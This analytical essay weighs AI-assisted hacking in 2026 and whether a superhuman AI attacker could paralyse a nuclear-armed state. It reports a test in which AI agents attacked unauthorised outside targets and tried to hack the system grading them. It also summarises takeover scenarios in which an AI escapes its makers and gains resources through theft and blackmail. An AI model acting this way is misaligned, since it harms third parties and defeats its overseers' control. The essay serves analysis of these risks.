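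Much of this depends on the tenfold cost cut. Pimpale bases it on the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend between 28 and 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 or 22 per cent on administration. Even if AI did all of that work for nothing, about a third to a half of the cost would remain, so parts and manufacturing would also have to become three to five times cheaper. He does give reasons to expect savings there. For example, some satellite components sell for over $100,000 but contain perhaps a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. A threefold cut seems easier to defend than a tenfold one. At his example prices, a threefold cut would leave interceptors costing more than three times as much as missiles.

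Pimpale sees only a small role for hacking. He thinks attackers probably couldn't hack launch-on-warning systems outright, but they might use AI that is good at finding flaws to confuse or delay these systems, or to make leaders trust them less. A few minutes' delay could matter a great deal if missiles from a nearby submarine needed only ten minutes to arrive.

The satellites and interceptors he describes would be visible for years before they were ready. A rival could respond by building more missiles, keeping them on higher alert or sabotaging the AI projects behind the threat. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, argues, however, that nuclear weapons only buy time for a country without comparable AI, because it cannot improve its forces quickly enough. That may be right over decades, but it is much less convincing for the next few years, since shipyards and rocket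 factories work more slowly than software, and the lagging country needs to keep only a few submarines hidden.

A secret intrusion would give the rival no such warning, so Gartzke and Lindsay's problem could get worse if AI made intrusions easier. Fear of an intrusion could also do harm by itself. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states are more likely to adopt AI in ways that could make a crisis escalate at machine speed if they lack confidence in their second strike. Players in the 2023 war games behaved similarly when they learned that their command systems were vulnerable. A government that suspects hackers are in its launch network may try to protect itself by taking people out of the decision, which would leave fewer people to catch a false alarm like the one in 1979.

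## How well do AI systems hack in 2026, and what still limits them?

People carried out nearly all the cyber operations known before 2026, spending months finding flaws and learning their way around networks. AI models can now do much of this in hours, so breaking into office networks takes far less work. There is much less evidence that the models can damage the machinery behind those networks.

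### From Mythos to Zero Energy

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos and said it was too good at hacking to release. Goldstein writes in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* that Mythos had found thousands of zero-days, 99 per cent of which were still open to attack at the time of the announcement. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code that had passed five million tests. Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask Mythos for a way into a program in the evening and have a working exploit the next morning. The skilled researchers in RAND's 2017 study took a median of 22 days to write an exploit after finding a flaw.

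Anthropic gave a version of the model to dozens of organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Goldstein expected rival AI companies to catch up within months, and OpenAI did.

Finding a flaw is only one part of an attack. To test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, evaluators have it try to break into a simulated network called a cyber range. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a range called The Last Ones that imitates a small, weakly defended company. Mythos was the first model to complete it, in April. The institute then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that helps organisations defend themselves.

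The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, the hardest of these ranges, in every run they completed. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. These results do not prove that the model never fails, because a model that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

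The conditions also favoured the attacker. The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The safeguards matter least, because a hostile state could use a model that has none. The absence of defenders matters more. Maschmeyer argues that hackers are slow because they have to stay unnoticed, which an attacker in an unwatched network does not have to worry about. But real defenders do not always respond, as the Ukrainian power companies showed in 2015.

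In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC treated the result as a large change. It advised organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

Both ranges simulate company networks, so success on them does not show that a model could operate pumps or breakers. A hacker who had compromised such a network would be roughly where Sandworm was in 2015, when it had broken into the office networks of the Ukrainian power companies but still had to learn how to run an unfamiliar grid.

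### What hackers do with AI

In September 2026, researchers at Google and Anthropic described several cases of states and criminals using groups of AI agents to automate attacks. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, adds that hackers were using agents to build surveillance operations, extort companies and look for zero-days. Some tried Anthropic's Claude, ran into its safeguards and switched to open-source models. Researchers at the company Calif also used AI to help build a worm that could take over accounts on the Chinese messaging app WeChat and spread to each victim's contacts without anyone clicking on anything.

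Such cases were still a small part of cybercrime. Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company, counted 7,500 extortion attacks in the first nine months of 2026, already more than in all of 2025. Some of the criminals may have used AI tools, but the company found no case in which AI ran the attack (Wilson, 2026, *The AI cyber threat is already here*). Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm, told Wilson that hackers mostly use AI to trick people into handing over their passwords, and they have little reason to pay for a zero-day when that works.

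Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates in late September, but that attacks had not risen comparably. Two months later, Britain's NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Orange's figures stop when that rise began, so they are consistent with the NCSC's statement.

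The NCSC said that AI had made these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But they exploited no new weaknesses, and the agents' tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also accidentally reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

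So far, AI has mainly let attackers use familiar methods more often. Finding zero-days would matter more to a state attacking a well-guarded military network, where stolen passwords and known flaws may not be enough. Hutchins suspects that China, Russia and the United States are saving their best zero-days for later. If so, public records of attacks will understate what these states can do.

### Freezers and waterworks

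In October 2026, hackers changed the temperature settings of refrigerators in French supermarkets and spoiled the food. The Paris prosecutor's office counted about 700 victims (Martin, 2026, *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*). Three weeks later, on 2 November, somebody did the same to shops in several other countries, including more than 50 in Belgium. One Swedish supermarket found its freezers set to 50°C.

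The hackers did not need AI to break into the French refrigerators. The refrigerators were connected directly to the internet and still had their default passwords, the head of the NCSC said in ABC News' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026). Many of the controllers were old models that their maker no longer updated. Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace said that nobody had used a zero-day. AI might have helped the hackers find so many exposed controllers, but no evidence of this has come out.

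French authorities blamed Iran for an attack on hundreds of refrigerators that ruined tens of millions of euros' worth of food, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing* (2026). If they are right, a country at war with the United States caused expensive physical damage in Europe by changing a temperature setting. Such an attack can cheaply annoy several governments, but it seems unlikely to make any of them offer a concession. The second wave is another example of a cyberweapon that worked twice, because three weeks was too short for thousands of shopkeepers to learn that their freezers had passwords.

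AI's role in the attacks on American water utilities is less clear. American agencies have warned that hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards were targeting industrial controllers, and intruders gained control of pumps and valves in several states. Wilson lists these attacks among the year's hacks without connecting them to AI, and they resemble what Iranian hackers were already doing by hand.

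### Amodei's swarm

In 2026, OpenAI tested how well a group of AI agents could hack, with the usual safety filters off, before releasing the model behind them. The agents attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. They also tried to break into the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

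Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought that people were wrong to dismiss the OpenAI incident. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet and hold it as a lasting botnet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His reasons were that AI had been improving much faster since the summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that the agents in the incident had already shown they would attack things on their own initiative. He thought a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could have caused a catastrophe.

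Amodei was describing what a swarm might be able to do, not predicting that one will do it. He was also arguing for AI companies to slow down, so Lawson's point that such warnings serve a political purpose applies to him too. The figure is not absurd, given that NotPetya cost about $10 billion and the estimated cost in the standard version of the Lloyd's blackout scenario was $243 billion.

Security specialists objected at once. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible because its many networks run different technology. She also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea far-fetched and complained that Amodei had not shown how anyone would carry it out. The complaint is fair, because Amodei names no flaw or supplier through which the swarm would spread,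 and this makes it hard to say which defence would stop it.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute pointed to the cost of computing. An ordinary botnet costs its owner little because it runs on its victims' machines, but a swarm of AI agents needs a model. The company running a commercial model can notice the agents and cut them off, while an open model needs computers that somebody has to pay for.

The Zero Energy test allows a rough estimate of the cost. At $50 each, 100,000 break-ins would cost $5 million, which any large state could afford. Keeping the agents running would cost more. The quickest run cost about $9 an hour, so a million agents running around the clock would cost some $230 million a day. But a botnet does not need an agent on every machine, because an agent could break in, leave ordinary malware behind and move on. Cost is therefore a good objection only if the swarm keeps an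 agent running on every machine. The NCSC has also noticed attackers buying access to commercial models from illegal resellers, which makes the attackers harder to cut off.

The variety of networks is a better objection, though attackers can overcome some of it by targeting software that many networks share. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that swarms could cause many billions of dollars of damage today, and that they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. NotPetya and SolarWinds both spread through a supplier. Jack Nelson of Ivanti, which sells IT management software, said that agents making thousands of merely "good enough" decisions could be very disruptive. Neither man was really arguing that a swarm could take over everything.

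A botnet would also be poorly suited to paralysing a country, because its controller needs a working internet to send it commands. A government can disconnect its networks, as Iran did four hours into the war in 2026. An autonomous swarm might need fewer commands, but it would still lose contact with every machine its victims disconnected.

Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, a company that sells defences for industrial equipment, takes a middle position. He told Wilson that the threat is milder than the popular picture of it but more serious than most people know. He thinks talk of theoretical worst cases distracts people from the crime and state hacking that AI already assists. He also thinks defenders could win but will not. His business gives him a reason to say that defenders need more protection, but his view fits the autumn's evidence better than Amodei's or Notch's.

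Bridgewater Associates, a very large hedge fund, said in November that it was managing money on the basis of a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilising attack within a year, according to *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). If the risk had been that high every year since 1991, the chance of 35 years without such an attack would have been less than one in a million. Bridgewater's estimate makes sense only if AI has greatly increased the risk.

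### More flaws than anyone can fix

AI has sped up finding software flaws much more than fixing them. The software's maker has to write and test a fix. Each customer then has to check that the fix does not break other programs, and often has to restart machines that people are using. A model can help write and test the fix, but it cannot easily predict how the fix will affect, for example, a bank's 30-year-old payment system.

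Microsoft's November update fixed 1,252 vulnerabilities, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to the Washington Spectator's *Patch work* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the volunteers and companies who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand in October. Researchers using OpenAI and Google models found flaws that people had missed for more than a decade in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites.

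An organisation that receives this many fixes can install them slowly and stay exposed, or quickly and risk breaking something. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells automated hacking tests, said that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on. His comments appear in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), which also reports that attackers are known to have exploited only 1,363 of the 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, or about one in 73. Defenders could ignore most of the rest if they knew which ones would matter, but they usually have to guess. Attackers can also use AI to turn a newly announced flaw into an exploit before everyone has installed the fix.

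The surge in fixes hurts attackers too. In RAND's sample, outsiders found about 5.7 per cent of a secret stockpile's flaws each year. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official quoted by Reuters, said that AI is helping companies find ten times more vulnerabilities than before. If outsiders also found stockpiled flaws at ten times the earlier rate, a state would lose more than half of its zero-days every year. It could use AI to find new ones, but it would have to keep replacing them until the day of the attack. Neuberger thinks AI helps defenders more than attackers. The NCSC's Dave Chismon disagrees, because defenders cannot yet use it as freely as attackers can.

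They may both be right, but about different victims. A software company with good engineers can find and fix its own flaws before anyone attacks, but the owner of a discontinued freezer controller gets no fix.

### The outages of November 2026

Over six days in November 2026, computer failures stopped Microsoft's email service for most of a day, grounded departures at every American airport, delayed online banking and took down the National Security Agency's classified internal network. Many people suspected an attack, but American officials said there had been none and blamed the work of securing and updating old systems. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, said that companies' patching was at times causing "short-term disruption". *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that bank executives and NSA sources gave Congress a similar explanation.

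The organisations' own explanations fit that account less neatly. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, collected them.

| Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Email; at worst, over 80 per cent of the affected servers stopped responding | A defect in a fix from July, a surge in traffic, and nearly 14 per cent of capacity already offline |
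| Federal Aviation Administration | 17 of 22 air traffic control centres that handle planes en route | Two sites flooded the network with data, one of them during the installation of a new router |
| JPMorgan Chase | Online banking, with delays at other banks | A software bug |
| National Security Agency | Classified internal network | Routine maintenance |

Only Microsoft mentions a fix in its explanation, and it had released that fix four months earlier. The aviation authority was replacing old copper wiring with fibre-optic cable, which has little to do with AI finding flaws. Rubio himself said that the failures had different causes, and Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complained in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) that "no one has fully explained anything". Hurried patching could plausibly have caused some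 outages that month, but it is a poor explanation for the two largest, at least going by what their owners have published. The federal board that used to investigate serious cyber incidents has had no members since January 2025, so nobody independent has examined the outages together.

The outages are still useful evidence about a cyber Pearl Harbor. An accidental fault in one network grounded a whole country's aircraft, which suggests that an attacker who found the same weakness could do it too. The aviation authority lifted the ground stop by the next day, and an attacker who wanted a longer one would have had to interfere with the repair.

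Frequent accidents might also make an attack harder to recognize. The staff at the smaller Polish heat plant thought sabotage was a contractor's mistake. An American bank that expects its updates to go wrong could make the same error. This confusion would help an attacker who wanted time to do more damage, but not one who wanted the government to feel threatened.

### Breaking in and breaking things

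Experts told Wilson that the balance between hackers and defenders has so far shifted most in operational technology. Attacks on it used to require rare knowledge and months of expensive planning. A model that can read the manuals for every make of controller could plausibly save much of that time. Goldstein quotes Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, as saying that models like Mythos make it much easier for non-state groups to take down power plants and water systems, because the owners often have not updated the equipment in years.

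Public evidence that AI-assisted hacking can cause physical damage is still thin. The AI Security Institute's Zero Energy result concerns a company network, and the NCSC's reports of AI-assisted attacks describe familiar ways of getting in. CERT Polska thought an AI model had largely written one wiper, but it destroyed files, not machinery. In November the NCSC forecast AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026), but an attack on a water company may get no further than its office computers. Testing a model against real control equipment, with operators at their desks and the safety systems switched on, would provide much better evidence about physical damage than another test on a company network.

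Physical damage can be easy when a system has no safeguards. The freezers' controllers accepted any temperature, and the food then spoiled by itself. Turbines have protective relays and waterworks have limits and alarms, which an attacker has to know about and defeat before the operators step in. Even with a refrigerator, the owner may step in before the food spoils. A butcher in Athens found that somebody had set his to 150°C. A technician needed two hours to regain control of it, but the meat was fine, and the shop switched off the refrigerator's Wi-Fi.

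## Would a superhuman attacker escape these limits?

Even a far more skilful hacker could not have reached the Athens butcher's refrigerator from a distance once he had switched off its Wi-Fi. Skill would help much more with other obstacles. Sandworm spent months learning to run Ukraine's grid, but an AI that could read every manual and stolen file in an afternoon might need only days. Whether a superhuman attacker would escape the limits seen so far therefore depends on which of them come from a shortage of skilled people and which come from the world outside the computer.

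A superhuman attacker would be an AI, or a state using one, that hacks far better than the best human teams. Dario Amodei has written that current models already pose "very real risks" to cybersecurity, according to Free Press Journal's *Biological Risks May Soon Follow*, but nobody has publicly shown that a model can wreck well-guarded machinery.

The case for such an attacker also assumes that its AI is well ahead of the victim's defensive AI, which may never happen. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if AI abilities jumped very quickly, because gradual progress would give other states time to build similar systems.

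### What forecasters expect hacking to do

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant a lead big enough to let someone dominate the whole world, which is far more than an attacker needs to defeat one country. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of one chapter, lists hacking among six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control. The AI would use hacking to steal computers, money and infrastructure, and to escape from its makers. It would get its military force from another superpower, technology research.

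Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with the hacking superpower therefore beats every defender by definition, including defenders with AI of their own. This is reasonable for a thought experiment, but it assumes the answer to one of the hardest questions about a real attack, which is whether the attacker could beat defenders who also have AI.

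Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a stronger claim for hacking. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he writes that a lead of mere months might be enough, for example through hacking that "could shut down pre-superintelligence militaries". Shutting down an enemy's military would decide a conflict, but in the same sentence he gives the attacker new biological weapons and drone swarms that threaten enemy leaders, so he does not clearly say that hacking would be enough on its own. To destroy nuclear forces, he relies mainly on better sensors, tiny drones and missile defence.

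Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition used technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while at least 20,000 Iraqis died. This supports his claim that a technological lead can be decisive, but the coalition won with tanks, aircraft and guided bombs.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine a cyberweapon that could "comprehensively destroy" a state's critical infrastructure, but not its nuclear forces. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports a bolder idea in its survey of expert opinion, that cyberwarfare might completely disable a country's ability to retaliate. The paper includes this in a list of possible weapons and doesn't explain how it would work.

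Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tell the most detailed story, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, an AI called Sable copies itself out of the company that made it. It gains access to 2,000 specialised chips through some mix of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and diverted computers, and it sabotages rival AI projects. It cannot reach some military laboratories because their networks have no outside connection. Sable kills people with an engineered virus and replaces the dead workers with robots, but it does not try to paralyse the world's infrastructure, which it still needs.

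Yudkowsky and Soares offer these details as illustrations, not predictions. They explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. So Sable's failure to reach the military laboratories is poor evidence that they think isolation would protect anyone for long. But hacking has much the same role in their story as in Bostrom's list. The AI uses it to get money, computers and freedom, and kills people by other means.

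*AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, from Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, argues that AI could defeat humanity without being smarter than people, by multiplying until its copies rivalled humanity in numbers and resources. Hacking could help it get computers to run those copies.

An AI acting for itself would have a good reason to avoid a cyber Pearl Harbor, since a long blackout would shut down the data centres it runs on. A state attacking a foreign country would not have this problem. But the threat of nuclear retaliation would restrain an AI less than a state, because an AI has no cities to lose and its victims might not know where to strike.

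Several critics doubt that greater intelligence would necessarily bring power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's advantage over people to a person's advantage over a mouse, but the computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, asks whether it might be more like an elephant's advantage over a mouse. According to a Lawfare review of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Barnett and Scher work at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares and think extinction is likely, but their *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists how a country might turn a lead in AI into a decisive advantage as a question for research.

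### Where more skill and labour would help

Good exploits are scarce mainly because few people can find and write them. A superhuman attacker could replace used exploits so easily that it would hardly need to save any for a war. The best counterargument is that even this attacker couldn't use a flaw the defender had already removed. Whether exploits stayed scarce would then depend on how fast each side worked, and an attacker well ahead in AI would at first find flaws faster than the defender could remove them.

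Reconnaissance is slow partly because there are few hackers to do it. The NSA programme described in Snowden's documents made full use of only about an eighth of its implants because it lacked people to operate them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that AI could end this shortage and produce far more attacks. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at 50 times human speed would do the work of 50 million people, or more than 16,000 for each of the roughly 3,000 US electric utilities.

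Amodei adds that the copies might have to wait for the physical world or the software they interact with to respond. An intruder who needs an administrator's password may have to wait until the administrator logs in, and working faster does not make an intruder harder to detect. Still, human work probably took up most of the months that Sandworm spent on reconnaissance.

The third shortage is of engineers who can design an attack for a particular plant. Lloyd's expected differences between power stations to limit the blackout in its scenario. Those differences would protect a country much less if the attacker could write a separate attack for every station. A better programmer would probably also have avoided the mistake with network addresses that spoiled Sandworm's 2016 attack on protective relays. But the attacker would still have to know what each station contains, and even a well-written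 attack can fail if it is based on an out-of-date diagram.

### Where the outside world gets in the way

Some facts an attacker needs are not on any computer it can reach. If nobody has recorded 20 yes-or-no facts about a plant, such as whether an engineer has bypassed a certain alarm, the plant could be in any of 2^20, or about a million, states. An attacker that reasons better can work out which states are likely, but not which one the plant is actually in.

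A superhuman attacker could get around much of this. It could piece together a plant's design from suppliers' records, contractors' emails and photographs, choose an attack that works on most of the likely versions, and skip the plants it knows least about. This seems plausible for ordinary power stations, which buy standard equipment from a few suppliers, but much less so for a submarine's launch system or an isolated military network, where very little information leaks out and someone has to carry the code in. An AI could bribe or trick a person into doing that, as human spies do, but the person might get caught.

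Manual and mechanical controls are harder to overcome. No program can open a breaker that a crew has switched to local control, or disable a purely mechanical safety device, such as the spring-loaded bolt that stops some steam turbines when they spin too fast. An AI could instead try to deceive the crews, perhaps by imitating a supervisor's voice on the phone and sending them to the wrong substation, or telling them to reconnect a line at a dangerous moment. Many owners are also replacing mechanical devices with electronic ones, which a program might be able to disable.

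Recovery time also depends on the number of crews. In 2015, Ukrainian crews restored about 30 substations within six hours. If an attacker opened the breakers at 3,000 substations in a country with ten times as many crews, restoring them at the same rate per crew would take about 60 hours. False orders could prolong the work until the crews realised what was happening and agreed on passwords or met in person. The delay would be serious, but it would still last only days.

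Repairing ruined machines depends on factories, lorries and trained people, so computing power alone cannot speed it up much, which helps the attacker. An AI that could get past the safety devices at enough substations might destroy more transformers than a country could replace in a year. It could then wipe the computers of the companies that make and move new ones. The defender's AI could plan the repairs well, but the burnt-out transformers would still have to be replaced.

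Sceptics reply that software can push a machine only as far as its design allows, and that some protective devices have no network connection. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many large transformers an attacker could destroy through commands alone. Sceptics should be least confident on this point, because a high number would undermine much of their case.

A large attack is also hard to test. A superhuman attacker could build excellent simulations and check them with small experiments disguised as faults. This might work, since staff at the smaller Polish heat plant mistook sabotage for a contractor's error. But such tests would show only how a turbine or a bank's network behaves, not how a government, its generals and millions of frightened people would react if everything failed on the same day. The attacker would have to predict that reaction from past wars and disasters that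 were quite different.

Gartzke's objection that an attacker needs forces to exploit the confusion may be the one that changes most. An attacker who seized enough networked drones, robots and self-driving vehicles could use them to block repair crews or even guard buildings, without sending any soldiers. Few countries now have enough of these machines for an attacker to hold a city with them. The machines also need charging and repair, and their owners can try to disconnect them. But armies and companies are buying more of them, which gives a hacker more force to use.

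### How much would the trade-offs loosen?

Maschmeyer expects his subversive trilemma, the trade-off between speed, intensity and control, to hold for AI attackers too, and he is probably right. A superhuman attacker could beat Sandworm on all three at once, but it would still have to give up some control to go even faster. That trade-off would not protect a country if even a hurried attack were strong enough to paralyse it.

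How much faster an attack could become depends on how much of the preparation is waiting. Suppose that 80 per cent of the 19 months before the 2015 blackout went on thinking and programming, and the other 20 per cent on waiting for people and equipment. An AI that worked 100 times faster would need

19 × (0.2 + 0.8/100) ≈ 4 months.

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. As the rest of a job speeds up, the part that does not soon takes most of the time. Even an infinitely fast AI would need 3.8 months. If only 2 per cent of the time was spent waiting, the total would fall to about 17 days. Nobody has measured the real share of waiting time, and a clever attacker could reduce it, for example by sending every employee a convincing email instead of waiting for one person to open a less convincing one.

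Better hiding would let the attacker enter more networks, but there would still be a trade-off between reach and secrecy. With 100 footholds, cutting each one's monthly risk of discovery from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would raise the chance that all of them stay hidden for a year from about six in a million to about 89 per cent. If the attacker then spread to 10,000 networks, the chance would fall back to about six in a million. An attacker that could survive a few discoveries would do better than these figures suggest.

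A superhuman attacker would also have more control over which computers it damaged. NotPetya spread to companies all over the world because it had no way of checking whose computer it was on or whether damaging it would help Russia. An AI directing an attack could check each victim first. It would be less able to predict how thousands of damaged systems would affect each other, such as whether a failure at a foreign bank would spread to banks in the attacker's own country.

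### When defenders search for flaws too

In the scenario so far, the attacker's AI improves while the defenders' does not. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what would happen if both sides put more effort into finding flaws. They compare the defender to a country building a wall along its border. Half a wall is nearly useless because the enemy can go around it, so finishing the wall much more than doubles its value.

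In their model, a system contains N flaws, and neither side's discoveries make the other's more or less likely. If the attacker finds a flaws and the defender finds d, the attacker can expect to have

Z = a × (N − d)/N

zero-days, which is the number it found multiplied by the share that the defender missed. The table applies this to a system with 1,000 flaws. In the last column, the attacker finds ten times as many as the defender, until it has found them all.

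| Flaws the defender finds | Zero-days if the attacker finds as many | Zero-days if the attacker finds ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 99 |
| 100 | 90 | 900 |
| 500 | 250 | 500 |
| 900 | 90 | 100 |
| 990 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so better tools give the attacker more zero-days. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, further progress leaves the attacker with fewer. A tenfold lead for the attacker makes the dangerous period much worse, raising the peak from 250 zero-days to 900. But the lead hardly matters once the defender has found 900 of the 1,000 flaws, because at most 100 can still be zero-days.

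The security researcher Eric Rescorla had claimed that defenders gain little from looking for flaws, because attackers have seldom found the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe use their model to show that this can be true while both sides find only a small share of the flaws, and stop being true once they find a larger share.

A defender is still at risk when ten zero-days remain, because one may be enough to enter a network, although paralysing a country would probably take many. The model also assumes that finding a flaw is equivalent to fixing it, but a waterworks may run for years without installing a fix. And it covers only zero-days, not stolen passwords or employees who fall for a trick.

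The basic model also assumes that programmers add no new flaws. If they add 100 a month and defenders find and fix 10 per cent of the existing flaws each month, the number settles at 100/0.1, or 1,000. If defenders fix 90 per cent, it settles at about 111. Faster defenders would leave attackers far fewer flaws to exploit, but some would always remain. The model also leaves out an effect that helps defenders, which is that both sides are more likely to find the same flaws if they use similar AI tools.

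Forecasts disagree over how long AI would favour attackers. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts a short window for attackers and then an advantage for defenders, partly because the biggest organisations and security companies have the most data for training defensive AI. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that AI may help attackers more, and gives the rising cost of running the best models as one reason. A large state could afford this more easily than a small water company. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) re-examines nine arguments that favour attackers and nine that favour defenders, and finds 44 likely effects of AI but no overall advantage for either side.

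Defenders would need to change how they work to reach the safer end of the table. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that people cannot match the scale of AI attacks, so defenders need AI agents that attack their own systems to find weaknesses first. Large banks and software companies could do this soon. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* warns about organisations that are slow to adopt new defences. These probably include many of the utilities that a country depends on in a crisis, and a superhuman attacker could target those first.

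### Software that comes with a proof

Defenders could also write programs with fewer flaws to begin with. Testers normally run a program on many inputs and look for failures, but they cannot try every possible input. A single 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible values, and checking a billion a second would take more than 580 years. With formal verification, a programmer instead writes a mathematical proof that the program behaves correctly for every input, and a computer checks each step.

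This already works for small programs. In 2009, Australian researchers completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. It covered roughly 9,000 lines of code and took about 20 person-years. The Pentagon's research agency later had software built on seL4 installed in an unmanned helicopter and gave a team of hackers control of one part of the helicopter's computer. The hackers could not break out of that part to interfere with the flight.

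Verified software is rare because proofs take so much work to write. AI could greatly reduce that work, and superhuman AI might be able to verify most of the software that a power grid relies on. This would be a better defence than finding flaws one at a time, because even a superhuman attacker can't find flaws that a proof has ruled out.

But a proof covers only the properties that were specified. If the specification doesn't require a breaker to stay open while people work on the line, a verified program might close it. A proof about software also usually assumes that the processor works as its designers intended. In 2018, researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that could leak secrets even from programs with no ordinary bugs. And a verified program will still accept commands from an intruder who has an administrator's password.

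An attacker facing verified software would therefore turn to people, hardware and mistakes in the specification. Deploying the software would also take years, since power companies keep equipment for decades and would have to replace or reprogram it site by site. The need for physical work, which protects a country by slowing down attacks, also slows down improvements to its defences. A state that gained a large lead in AI before its rivals had installed verified software would mostly face the software in use today.

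### From breach to surrender

Suppose a state with such a lead tries, by hacking alone, to make a nuclear-armed rival give up a disputed province. In the first few months, its AI finds flaws in firewalls, office software and control equipment, and enters tens of thousands of networks. Given the assumed lead, the state can get this far without any other means.

The AI then learns how the rival's power stations, telephone networks and banks work, mostly from stolen files. The isolated networks that control the rival's weapons are harder to reach, because the attacker needs a spy, a bribed contractor or a chance to tamper with equipment before delivery. If the attacker leaves these networks alone, the rival's forces can still fight.

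On the chosen day, the AI opens breakers across the country and wipes the computers of banks and phone companies, which it can do by hacking alone. It also tries to ruin generators and transformers, but whether it succeeds depends on safety devices as well as its skill.

By the third day, crews are restoring power by hand, and the government has disconnected the railways and arms factories from outside networks, so the AI can no longer reach them. If it has already destroyed enough transformers, the power shortage will last without further attacks. Otherwise, the attacker needs missiles, saboteurs or captured drones to stop the repairs.

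Meanwhile the rival's nuclear forces are on alert, and the attacker cannot be sure that any sabotage of them has worked. It has to hope that the rival would rather lose a province than start a nuclear war. That hope is reasonable if the blackout has killed few people, but much riskier if thousands have died. The rival might also send its army against the attacker without using nuclear weapons, and the attacker would probably need an army of its own to stop it.

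Next, the attacker has to make its demand, which means giving up any chance of staying anonymous. The rival's leaders have to believe that the attacks will end if they agree. They also need working communications to discuss the demand and order their troops out of the province, so an attacker that has cut every line may have to restore some of them first.

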